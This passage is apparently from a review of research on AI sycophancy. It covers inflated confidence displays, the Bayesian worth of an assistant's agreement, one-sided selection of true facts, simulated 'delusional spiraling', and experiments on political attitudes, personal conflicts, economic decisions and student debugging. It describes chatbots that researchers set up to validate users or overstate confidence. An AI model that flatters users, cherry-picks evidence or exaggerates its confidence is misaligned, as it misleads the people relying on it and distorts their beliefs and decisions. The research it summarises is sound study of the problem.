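| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.39 | 116 | 132 |
| 0.6 | 124 | 149 |
| 0.8 | 132 | 166 |
| 1 | 140 | 182 |

Exaggeration pushes a user who already gives the advice the right weight well past the assistant's own estimate, and it doesn't help a user who ignores advice. If users instead decline, adopt or compromise at random, in the proportions of the earlier made-up example, their average weight is still 0.39, but exaggerating raises the typical error from 7.4 to 8.9. The best exaggeration for such users stretches the gap by about 17%, which lowers the typical error only from 7.42 to 7.35. Most of the remaining error comes from people who decline the advice, and exaggerating doesn't change their answers.

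The exaggerated figure also depends on the user's first estimate. Someone who started at 180 would hear 98 from the same assistant on the same question, and two colleagues who compared the answers they got would quickly see that something was wrong.

On a question with two possible answers, the assistant can exaggerate only its confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether this helps. They reused the slider procedure from the earlier comparison of AI and human labels, with four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. The advice appeared as a mark on the participant's confidence scale. The "AI" advice was actually the average response of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.

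The researchers first fitted the activation-integration model to people's responses, using one small neural network for each of its two stages. They then looked for the way of displaying confidence that would give the best final answers from these simulated users. If *A* is the log-odds of the AI's real confidence in its recommended answer, the displayed confidence was

1 / (1 + e^−(α*A* + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence equals the AI's real confidence. Raising β increases the displayed confidence for every answer, and raising α makes it climb faster as the AI becomes surer. For example, with both set to 1, the display would show 60% confidence as 80% and would never show less than 73% for a recommendation. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends. The best-fitting β was large, so the display showed fairly high confidence even when the AI was very unsure.

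In simulation, inflating the advice's stated confidence raised the accuracy of final answers by 1.9 percentage points when the advice was right 79% of the time, and by 3.1 points when it was right 85% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new participants in the US for each task and randomly showed them either real or inflated confidence. Inflated confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks, most clearly where the advice was best. They repeated two of the tasks in the UK, again with 50 people per task.

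| Task | People's accuracy before advice | Accuracy of the advice | Effect of inflated confidence on final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | 64% | 90% | Larger gain in the US; +8.5 points in the UK |
| Recognizing cities | 71% | 87% | Larger gain in the US; +1.7 points in the UK |
| Detecting sarcasm | 73% | 78% | Smaller effect in the US |
| Predicting incomes | 70% | 78% | Smaller effect in the US |

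The improvement was statistically significant when Vodrahalli and colleagues combined the data from the two countries. This is evidence that reporting confidence accurately does not always produce the most accurate decisions. But the conditions favored exaggeration. The advice was better than the participants' own judgment on every task, and participants never learned whether a particular answer was right. In Sah and colleagues' study, people without feedback gave confident advisers the most weight. Vodrahalli and colleagues also assumed that users would not change their behavior as they got used to the AI. They describe their methods as "not currently suitable for practical use" and accept that their AI could mislead people. The argument for overstating confidence to users who discount advice also implies that an AI should understate its confidence to users who trust it too much.

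The later experiments on language models did not use this formula, but they give some reason to doubt that it applies to chatbots. Wu and colleagues found no sign that emphatic wording persuades people more than a plain statement, so a chatbot that already answers plainly may have little to gain by sounding surer. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, a display that increased agreement with the AI did not increase accuracy, because the AI was no more reliable than a coin flip.

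### Objections to exaggerating

One objection to overstating confidence is that it misleads the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues reply that it can act as a nudge. People are bad at interpreting probabilities, so someone who reads "70%" may give it too little weight, and a higher figure may leave them with a more accurate belief. This defense is reasonable if the user only needs the figure to choose an answer. But people also use it to decide whether to check the answer, and Sah and colleagues found that they check confident advisers less. A user might also repeat the figure to a colleague who takes it literally. If people give good advice too little weight, the assistant could tell them so and still report its real confidence.

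Exaggeration also magnifies the effect of the assistant's mistakes. If the right answer in the numerical example is 100, an honest report leaves the user off by 16 and an exaggerated one by 32. Average accuracy still rises for some users, because the assistant has better judgment than they do and corrects more errors than it introduces. This fits the larger gains that Vodrahalli and colleagues saw where the advice was best. The same reasoning fails when the user knows more than the assistant, as an expert might.

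Even when an assistant is right more often than the user on average, exaggerating its confidence can hide the cases where the user is more likely to be right. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of the questions it feels sure about and 65% of the rest, with equal numbers of each, and the user is right on 70% of both. If the assistant reports its confidence honestly, the user can follow it on the first group, keep their own answers on the second, and be right 82.5% of the time. If it sounds equally sure about everything, a user who always follows it will be right only 80% of the time. The formula that Vodrahalli and colleagues used partly avoids this problem because it still shows higher confidence for answers the assistant is surer about, but a high minimum confidence leaves less room to show the difference.

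The remaining objection is that users who notice the exaggeration will discount the advice more. The best reply is that many won't notice, because they rarely learn whether an answer was right. When Sah and colleagues' participants did learn this, they rated confident advisers who were wrong as less credible than unsure advisers who were wrong, but they did not give the confident advisers' advice significantly less weight. However, those sessions covered at most ten photographs, while people may use the same assistant for years and hear about its mistakes from others.

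If users did respond by halving the weight they give the assistant, from 0.39 to about 0.19, exaggerating would gain nothing. The report of 182 would bring them only to 116, the same estimate they reached before with the honest report. If the assistant then went back to honest reports, users would move only to about 108. The reply also assumes that users stay unaware of the assistant's errors, which is when a wrong answer is least likely to be caught.

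Showing users how accurate the assistant is looks like a better remedy. When Sah and colleagues gave participants free feedback, they gave accurate advisers a weight of 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53. Without feedback, the weights were 0.77 and 0.79. Feedback helped people put more weight on good advice than on bad, whereas a confident tone raises the weight of both.

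## What agreement does to a user's belief

When an assistant agrees with a user, it doesn't give them a different answer to consider, but it can still make them more confident in their own. Whether that added confidence is justified depends on how the assistant would have replied if the user had been wrong.

### What an agreement is worth

If the caption writer says that the Suez Canal opened in the twentieth century and the assistant says yes, the writer will probably feel surer. But an assistant that would have said yes to any century has given the writer no reason to. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this precise:

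odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the user is right / chance of agreement if the user is wrong)

In the earlier example, the user is right on 70% of two-choice questions and the assistant on 80%, with independent errors. Before the user asks, the odds that their answer is right are 7 to 3. An honest assistant agrees 80% of the time when the user is right and 20% when the user is wrong, so its agreement multiplies the odds by four. That makes them 28 to 3, or about a 90% chance that the user is right.

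Now suppose the assistant yields to the user in a share *y* of the cases where its own judgment differs from theirs. The probability that it agrees is then 0.8 + 0.2*y* when the user is correct and 0.2 + 0.8*y* when the user is mistaken.

| Yielding rate | Agreements per 100 questions | Of these, user is right | Chance that an endorsed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 62 | 56 | 90% |
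| 25% | 71.5 | 59.5 | 83% |
| 50% | 81 | 63 | 78% |
| 75% | 90.5 | 66.5 | 73% |
| 100% (always agrees) | 100 | 70 | 70% |

As the assistant yields more often, its agreement quickly loses value because most of the additional answers it endorses are wrong. The user is wrong on 24 of the 38 questions where the two judgments differ. Disagreement keeps its value, at least if the assistant yields at random. When the assistant disagrees, the user has a 37% chance of being right, whatever the yielding rate. But at a rate of 50%, the user hears 19 warnings instead of 38.

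A user who knows how often an assistant yields can allow for it. A user who mistakes an assistant that always agrees for an honest one will be 90% sure of every answer, but only 70% of the answers will be right. An honest assistant makes the user more confident in some answers and less confident in others, and if the user interprets its replies correctly, their average confidence stays at 70%.

Even when the assistant agrees honestly, the user's chance of being right is below 90% if the two tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where the user also gets wrong every question the assistant gets wrong, agreement raises that chance only to 78%. This is no better than agreement from an assistant whose errors are independent of the user's but who gives in half the time when it disagrees.

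### Examples chosen to fit the user's view

An assistant can also support a user's view by choosing which facts to mention. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) illustrates this with two questions about intermittent fasting. A user who suggests that fasting works hears that studies have found benefits for weight management. A user who suspects it is a fad hears that studies find no clear advantage over ordinary calorie restriction. Both replies could be true, but each user hears the evidence that fits their view.

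*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites an experiment by Batista and Griffiths on how people are affected when an assistant selects examples to fit their hypothesis. Batista and Griffiths start from a mathematical argument. Suppose an assistant gives a user examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true. A rational user who takes them for a fair sample of the world will grow more confident with each one but get no closer to the truth.

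The experiment used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, in which people try to work out the hidden rule behind number sequences such as 2, 4, 6. Here the rule was "even numbers". Many people would guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two. If the assistant offers 8, 10, 12, the example fits both the guess and the real rule, so it seems to confirm the guess.

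Suppose only a tenth of the sequences allowed by the real rule also fit the narrow guess. A user who thinks the assistant draws its examples at random from those the rule allows should find 8, 10, 12 ten times as likely under the narrow rule, and should multiply the odds of that rule by ten. Three such examples would multiply the odds by a thousand. But an assistant that picks examples to match the guess would have offered the same ones under either rule, so they give no evidence about which rule is right.

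In the experiment, 557 participants interacted with AI agents over several rounds. Some used an unmodified GPT chatbot, some used agents instructed either to confirm their hypothesis or to challenge it, and others saw random sequences of even numbers. Between the first and third rounds, confidence rose by 5.4 points with the unmodified chatbot and by 9.5 with the confirming agent, a difference small enough that Batista and Griffiths treat the two as equivalent. Confidence fell by 20.6 points with the challenging agent and by 56.8 with random sequences. Only 5.9% of participants who used the unmodified chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences.

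The random sequences probably worked so well because one like 14, 2, 90 immediately rules out the narrow guess. The chatbot could have given such an example, but it may have taken a request for help as a request for sequences that fit the guess. Many requests can reasonably be read that way, but doing so would distort the user's beliefs as much as trying to please them would. The puzzle is abstract and nothing depended on the answer, so the effect may differ in size for beliefs that people have held for years.

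### Repeated agreement

The effect can build up over a long conversation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a user who is trying to decide between two answers, one of them true, and starts out at even odds. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two answers, choosing each with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
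2. The assistant privately sees a few pieces of noisy evidence.
3. With probability π, it gives whichever reply most strengthens the view the user has just voiced. Otherwise it picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers simulated many such conversations and counted how often the user became almost certain of the false answer, an outcome they call catastrophic delusional spiraling. In one version, the assistant could invent evidence, while in another it had to tell the truth but could choose what to report. In both versions, a "naive" user assumed the assistant was impartial.

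Spiraling became more common among naive users as π rose. Restricting the assistant to true reports made spiraling less common, but the rate was still significantly above the baseline even at a π of 0.1.

True reports can lead a rational person to a false belief. Suppose a user wonders whether a supplement improves memory, and it doesn't. Trials are noisy, so 60% come out positive when a supplement works and 40% when it doesn't. The user keeps suggesting that this one works. Each time, the assistant looks at two new trials and reports a positive one if there is one.

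At least one of the two is positive 64% of the time, so in 25 replies the user typically hears about 16 positive trials and 9 negative ones. A user who thinks the assistant picked the trials at random multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each positive trial (60/40) and divides them by 1.5 for each negative one. Starting from even odds, this user ends up 94% sure that the supplement works. If the assistant had picked trials at random, about 10 of the 25 would have been positive, and the user would have ended up 88% sure that it doesn't work.

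Chandra and colleagues' model assumes that the user gets all their evidence from the assistant, never checks it, and keeps talking. It also assumes that the assistant can tell which view the user currently favors and which reply would support it best. People with other sources of information should be harder to mislead. The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the title could mislead readers, because the naive user reasons perfectly from a false assumption about where the evidence comes from. The model therefore shows that weighing evidence well is not enough to protect someone who is wrong about how the assistant selected it.

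### Effects on political attitudes

Experiments on political attitudes suggest that agreement also makes real users more certain, though by much less than in the simulations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. According to Hedrih (2026), 1,083 Americans in the first experiment rated their view of gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the participant's view, told it to question that view, or gave it no instructions. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

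*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The researchers predicted that the chatbot without instructions would increase extremity, but it did not do so significantly. Conlon and Schwardmann also interpret the study as finding no effect of standard models on the four issues.

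So the effects come from a chatbot that researchers told to be agreeable, and they don't show that an ordinary one has the same influence. In Batista and Griffiths's study, an unmodified chatbot did about as much harm as one told to confirm, but the task was different. Participants needed examples that could prove them wrong, and the unmodified chatbot didn't supply them. A chatbot discussing abortion can easily mention arguments on both sides, and its developers may well have trained it to.

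The third experiment tried to separate the effects of one-sided facts and validation. When the chatbots gave facts, the agreeable one left people with more extreme attitudes than the challenging one did. When they only validated or disagreed, there was no such difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. These results fit the supplement example, where the damage comes from what the assistant leaves out. They also suggest that removing compliments from an assistant's replies would do little for accuracy if the selection of facts stayed the same.

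Political attitudes are partly a matter of values, so a more extreme attitude is not necessarily a mistake. The increase in certainty is harder to justify if people mistook a one-sided selection of facts for a balanced one, and they seem to have done so, since they generally saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased.

### What protects users

In the Bayes calculation, knowing the yielding rate fully corrects the user's confidence. A user who knows that the assistant yields half the time will be 78% sure after it agrees, and right 78% of the time. But the user still misses the warnings that the assistant withheld, because they can't tell which of the 81 endorsements conceal a disagreement.

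Knowing how an assistant selects its facts can help more. In the supplement example, a user who knows the assistant's method will treat a positive report as weak evidence, since the assistant would give one 84% of the time if the supplement worked and 64% if it didn't. A negative report is strong evidence, because both trials must have come out negative. The same 25 replies leave this user 95% sure that the supplement doesn't work. That is better than the 88% from randomly chosen trials, because each reply now reflects two trials instead of one.

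Real users would have to learn how sycophantic an assistant is while using it. Chandra and colleagues model this with an "informed" user, who knows that the assistant may be sycophantic and estimates its level of sycophancy, π, from its replies. Informed users spiraled much less often than naive ones at every level of sycophancy. With an assistant that could invent evidence, their rate of spiraling was still significantly above the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined once π reached about 0.6, because users could quickly detect such heavy sycophancy and stop trusting the replies. An assistant limited to true reports misled informed users more than one that could invent evidence, probably because selective truths are harder to detect statistically.

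The remaining risk for informed users must be small. When people who correctly understand how their evidence reaches them are 99% sure of something, they are wrong only about 1% of the time. So if they start from even odds, at most about one in a hundred can become 99% sure of the false answer, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) ran an extended version of the simulation. At a high level of sycophancy, about 45% of naive users became deluded, but almost no informed users did. Chandra and colleagues note that even a small rate matters when a billion people use chatbots.

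Konigsberg adds a second conversation, in which the user talks to someone who has not used the assistant. Informed users affected this listener's beliefs 85% to 95% as much as naive users did. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects users but hardly protects the people they talk to. However, Konigsberg measures the effect by comparing the listener's final belief with what it would have been if the user had consulted an impartial assistant. An informed user who distrusts a very sycophantic assistant learns little from it and has little to pass on. The measure counts the listener's resulting lack of knowledge the same as a false belief, so it probably overstates how much misinformation informed users spread.

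Real people may not use a warning as the simulated users do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o told to treat the user's actions as justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the AI "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." For others, the banner added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

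Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither banner significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. A small benefit is possible, because the estimates are consistent with a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. The banners also gave no indication of how often the chatbot would agree with someone who was wrong, and without that information even a perfect reasoner would not know how much to discount its agreement.

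Users could estimate the yielding rate by checking answers, but only if they check the assistant's endorsements. Yielding doesn't affect how often its disagreements are right. In the running example, that figure is 63% whether the assistant never yields or often does. Its endorsements are right 90% of the time if it never yields and 78% of the time if it often does.

Checking only surprising answers could also encourage sycophancy. Cheng and Reshidi model a company that wants its assistant to seem as reliable on a user's topic as it is on the topics the company advertises. A more reliable assistant can give answers further from what the user already believes, so the company has a reason to make a less reliable one exaggerate to look informed. If users check every answer equally often, exaggeration is still the company's best policy. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often,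 its best policy is to shift at least some answers toward the user's view, because users check those less. The model assumes that the company chooses its policy in advance and that users know what it is. The result suggests that checking some agreeable answers would make sycophancy less rewarding, though the assistant might then exaggerate instead.

Users can also give the assistant less to agree with. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how to reduce sycophancy, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models became more sycophantic the more certain the user claimed to be. "I am convinced" had a larger effect than "I believe", which had a larger effect than a plain statement. An assistant's agreement is therefore likely to be worth least to the users who sound most certain. If users don't reveal a view, the assistant can't defer to it. In the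 running example, the caption writer could ask when the canal opened without suggesting a date, and a matching answer would again be worth the full 90%.

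## What agreeable assistants do to final decisions

An assistant's agreement can make users more confident in an answer without changing what they do. A caption writer who was already going to print "twentieth century" by mistake will print it whether or not an assistant approves. Agreement changes the decision only if it pushes users further than they would have gone alone or replaces a correction they would have accepted. To measure this, researchers have to compare people who used an agreeable assistant with people who used a different one or none. Researchers made this comparison in three recent studies, and the results seem to conflict at first.

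### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of thirty. They took the set from earlier economics research, so they could not pick tasks to suit a result. Some tasks had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill from a schedule of rates. In others, such as splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, the best choice depended on the person. Most of the decisions could affect someone's pay, usually by a few dollars.

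Participants first said which of two directions they were leaning in. For about a third of the decisions, selected at random, they then chose without help. For the rest, they first chatted for up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, randomly set up as either a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The baseline chatbot imitated the style of consumer products like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version had the same prompt plus an instruction to "help them feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each chat began with a ready-made message, which participants could edit, describing the problem and their leaning.

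To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations, such as the stock fund's higher returns or the peace of mind that savings bring, and had another language model record which ones the chatbot raised. Of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised, 62% favored the participant's leaning. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration to someone whose leaning that consideration supported than to someone leaning the other way. Part of this could be reasonable, because a person who leans toward savings has revealed something about their attitude to risk. But supporting considerations outnumbered opposing ones in 28 of the 30 tasks, including at least five of the seven with a right answer.

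The main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, which would grow if a chatbot pushed people further the way they already leaned. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations among people who decided alone. The baseline chatbot shrank it by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with the two sides moving toward each other by similar amounts. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.03 standard deviations smaller than with no chatbot, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The added sycophancy therefore undid most of the convergence but did not make the gap wider than it was without a chatbot.

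Few experts had expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect the gap. Of these, 82.3% predicted that it would widen the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann drew the researchers' attention to sycophancy before asking, which may have made the predictions more pessimistic.

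A chatbot that gave everyone the same bad advice would also bring their choices together, so convergence doesn't show that choices improved. On the seven tasks with a right answer, the baseline chatbot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The estimated reduction for the more sycophantic chatbot was 0.10 or 0.04, depending on the statistical controls, and only the larger figure was significant. The other 23 tasks had no right answer, so nobody can say whether choices got better. Participants' certainty that they had chosen well rose by 0.12 standard deviations after the baseline chatbot and 0.19 after the more sycophantic one, so their certainty is a poor guide to how much the advice helped.

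Part of the convergence may also be an artifact of three tasks that offered only two options. If nearly everyone who leans toward an option ends up choosing it, anything that disturbs their choices, including confusion, can only move the group away from it. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these tasks with participants' certainty about which option was best, the overall convergence fell from 0.22 to 0.14 standard deviations. It was still statistically significant, and confusion alone would not explain why answers became more accurate.

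Individual tasks also showed little harm. The estimates pointed toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, which asked how much participants would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even marginally significant divergence, and one such result among 30 could easily be chance.

### How users could correct for sycophancy

The most likely explanation is that people learned something from the chatbot. Choices converged more in conversations where it stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing considerations. On tasks with a right answer, they also converged more when it mentioned a number close to that answer. Convergence was unrelated to how long people chatted or how many questions the chatbot asked, so extra thinking time probably doesn't explain it. Flattery predicted people's choices less well than the balance of considerations did. These are all correlations, because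 the researchers did not control what came up in each conversation.

The baseline chatbot raised more supporting considerations than opposing ones, and the two kinds seemed to have about equal influence, so it should have pushed people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple model in which it doesn't, because users expect some sycophancy and allow for it.

In the model, two users disagree about some quantity. One has a high first estimate and the other a low one. The assistant has its own estimate, *s*, and chooses a report, *m*, for each user that maximizes

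−(*m* − *s*)² + 2β*dm*

Here *d* is +1 for the user who leans high and −1 for the user who leans low, and β is the assistant's level of sycophancy. The squared term penalizes reports that differ from the assistant's own estimate, and the other term rewards reports in the direction the user leans. The best report is *m* = *s* + β*d*, which is the assistant's honest estimate shifted by β toward the user's side.

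Users don't know the exact shift, but from experience they expect one of a certain size, β̄. They subtract it from the report and move a share *w* of the way toward what is left. The gap between the two users then changes by

*w* × [2(β − β̄) − initial gap]

Sycophancy changes the result only if the shift is larger or smaller than users expect. Otherwise, β − β̄ is zero and the gap shrinks by the share *w*.

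Suppose one colleague forecasts a company's earnings at $120,000 and another forecasts $80,000. The assistant's own estimate is $100,000, and each colleague moves their forecast 40% of the way toward what they believe that estimate is. The table gives the figures in thousands of dollars.

| Shift the assistant adds | Shift the users expect | Reports | Estimates the users infer | Final forecasts | Gap |
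|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 112 and 88 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 and 90 | 100 and 100 | 112 and 88 | 24 |
| 10 | 0 | 110 and 90 | 110 and 90 | 116 and 84 | 32 |
| 30 | 10 | 130 and 70 | 120 and 80 | 120 and 80 | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 140 and 60 | 130 and 70 | 124 and 76 | 48 |

The assistant pushes the colleagues further apart only when the part of its shift they don't expect is more than half the initial gap, or 20 in this example. Below that, they end up closer together even if they are partly fooled.

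The same formula gives rough estimates for the experiment. If the baseline chatbot was about as sycophantic as people expected, they gave its advice a weight of about 0.21, well below the usual 0.39. The comparison is loose because the chatbot mostly offered considerations rather than a figure to move toward. At a weight of 0.21, the more sycophantic chatbot's unexpected shift would have been about 0.44 standard deviations, a little below the 0.51 at which choices would begin to diverge.

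Conlon and Schwardmann cite people who use AI less than weekly as evidence that users correct for sycophancy. With the baseline chatbot, these people's choices converged by only 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for more frequent users. The model would predict this gap if infrequent users underestimated how sycophantic chatbots are, but also if they gave the advice less weight. Another result fits the second explanation better. In the model, making the assistant more sycophantic should affect naive and experienced users equally if they give its advice the same weight. In the experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced convergence by about 0.23 standard deviations among frequent users and by only 0.06 among infrequent ones. Infrequent users also found the conversations less useful. The estimates are too noisy to decide between the two explanations, and they don't show that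 experience teaches people to correct for sycophancy.

In the model, sycophancy does harm even when users expect it. Users know the typical shift but not the exact one, so the assistant's reports are noisier than its own estimates, and a sensible user gives them less weight. In the earlier example, where the user's typical error is 10 and the assistant's is 5, the best weight for an honest assistant's report is 0.8, and the user's final error is 4.5. If the assistant instead shifts its reports, and the shift typically differs from its expected size by 5, the best weight falls to 0.67 and the final error rises to 5.8.

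A user can correct for an assistant's shift toward their view only if its report still reflects its own estimate. That may be the case when the assistant moves a forecast slightly toward the user's view or stresses one side of an argument. When it drops its own answer and endorses the user's, the user can't recover the original answer from the report. This is why, in the Bayes calculation, knowing how often the assistant yields corrected the user's confidence but not their mistakes.

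### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a much less reassuring conclusion in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only cases where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, eleven language models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases.

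They then ran three experiments. In two, people imagined being the poster in one of four such disputes and read either a reply that affirmed their actions or one that sided with the community. In the third, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Afterward, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, on a seven-point scale, for people who received affirming replies.

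| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, 804 people | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, 801 people | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat, 800 people | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues also examined the letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After the disapproving replies, 75% of the letters included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after the affirming ones. One possible reason is that the affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

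Making the reply warmer or more mechanical did not change these effects, nor did telling people that a human had written it. But affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's model, because a user who thinks an adviser is impartial has no reason to discount its praise.

For the imagined disputes, the community's verdict provides a standard, and the affirming replies moved people away from it. The verdict reflects the norms of one website, although the researchers report that their figures on how often models affirm people are similar when they use other judges. The real conflicts have no such verdict. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked for ambiguous situations so that participants' views could change. Some participants may well have been in the right, and a chatbot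 that disapproved of them would have made their view of the conflict less accurate. The live experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can change how people see a dispute, but not which chatbot made their view more accurate.

The three experiments also don't show what people would have thought without a chatbot. The affirming replies may have made them surer, the disapproving ones may have made them less sure, or both. The researchers considered adding neutral replies, but found that people often took these as approval. This suggests that an assistant that merely doesn't object can have some of the effect of one that agrees.

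### Novices who start from a wrong idea

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) shows the clearest damage to a measurable result. In the study, 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning tried to improve two faulty prediction programs, each with four planted errors. One error, for example, was training data in which one outcome was ten times as common as the other. Each student wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program with a chatbot's help. They used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

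Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate language model with access to the solutions identified the student's mistaken beliefs and passed them to the chatbot. Without further instructions, the chatbot tended to correct these beliefs. The sycophantic version also had instructions to support the student's ideas.

Students who used the less sycophantic chatbot achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score. Those who used the sycophantic one achieved 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was significant. Students' beliefs about the problem, weighted by how strongly they held them, also improved less with the sycophantic chatbot. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly, so the chatbots may have affected students' confidence in their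 ideas more than the number they got right.

Bo and colleagues report that students relied on bad advice in 47% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% of those with the corrective one. Part of this gap comes from the definition of over-reliance, which required the chatbot to have confirmed a mistaken idea, something the corrective chatbot rarely did. The program scores are therefore better evidence.

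Those scores still overstate what ordinary assistants would do. The corrective chatbot had help from a model that had seen the answers, and few real assistants have that help. The researchers also encouraged students to ask about their own theories. In trial runs, people asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, and the two chatbots behaved much alike. The study also can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot was worse than no help, because every student had a chatbot for both programs.

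### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict disappears when the comparisons are set side by side.

| Assistant | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline chatbot (Conlon and Schwardmann) | No chatbot | Choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together, with smaller errors |
| More sycophantic chatbot (Conlon and Schwardmann) | No chatbot | No significant change in the gap between choices |
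| More sycophantic chatbot (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Baseline chatbot | Choices 0.18 standard deviations further apart |
| Affirming replies (Cheng and colleagues) | Disapproving replies | People surer they were right and less willing to make amends |
| Sycophantic chatbot (Bo and colleagues) | Corrective chatbot | 5% of the possible improvement instead of 49% |

Whenever researchers compared two assistants, the more agreeable one left people closer to their initial view. The reassuring result comes from comparing an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. These findings can both be true, because an assistant that agrees too much may still tell people enough to be better than nothing. The comparison with no chatbot is relevant to someone deciding whether to consult an assistant, while the comparison between assistants is relevant to a developer deciding how much an assistant should agree.

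Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than their baseline. When they raised the share of supporting considerations from 62% to 77%, the gap between choices grew by 0.18 standard deviations. If the same relationship held in reverse, a chatbot that raised as many opposing considerations as supporting ones would bring choices about 0.14 standard deviations closer than the baseline did. That might not be an improvement, because a user whose leaning is correct should hear mostly support.

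The findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot made people's confidence diverge, but not their choices. Compared with people who decided alone, those leaning each way became slightly surer of their side, which widened the confidence gap between the two sides by 0.12 standard deviations. If the experiment had measured only confidence, its results would have suggested that sycophancy entrenches people in their views. Cheng and colleagues measured something close to confidence, along with what people said they were willing to do, but not whether anyone went on to apologize. The letters their participants wrote suggest that behavior would change too, but writing a letter for an experiment is easier than sending one.

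The subject of the advice probably matters too. On a question about taxes or forecasting, an assistant can offer much that the user hasn't thought of, and the user can check some of it against the description of the problem. In a personal conflict, the assistant has only the user's account. It can suggest how the other person may have felt, but only the user can find out, by asking that person. On the tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann classed as moral, the baseline chatbot brought choices together by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 on the others. Neither the smaller effect nor the difference was statistically significant, so this is only a hint that their results would be weaker for the disputes that Cheng and colleagues studied. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on questions tied to people's identity.

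The students in Bo and colleagues' study could run the program at any time and see several measures of its performance, but this did not protect them. The researchers had not told them which measure to improve, and when one outcome is much more common than the other, a program can look accurate by always predicting it. A poor score also doesn't show which idea was wrong. A novice may need the assistant's correction to interpret the results.

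### Whether users want more agreement

If people preferred the assistants that agreed with them most, developers would have a reason to make assistants more sycophantic than the ones in these experiments. The studies also seem to disagree about whether people have this preference. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. In the first imagined dispute and the live chat, people also trusted the affirming adviser's competence and integrity 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would go back to it.

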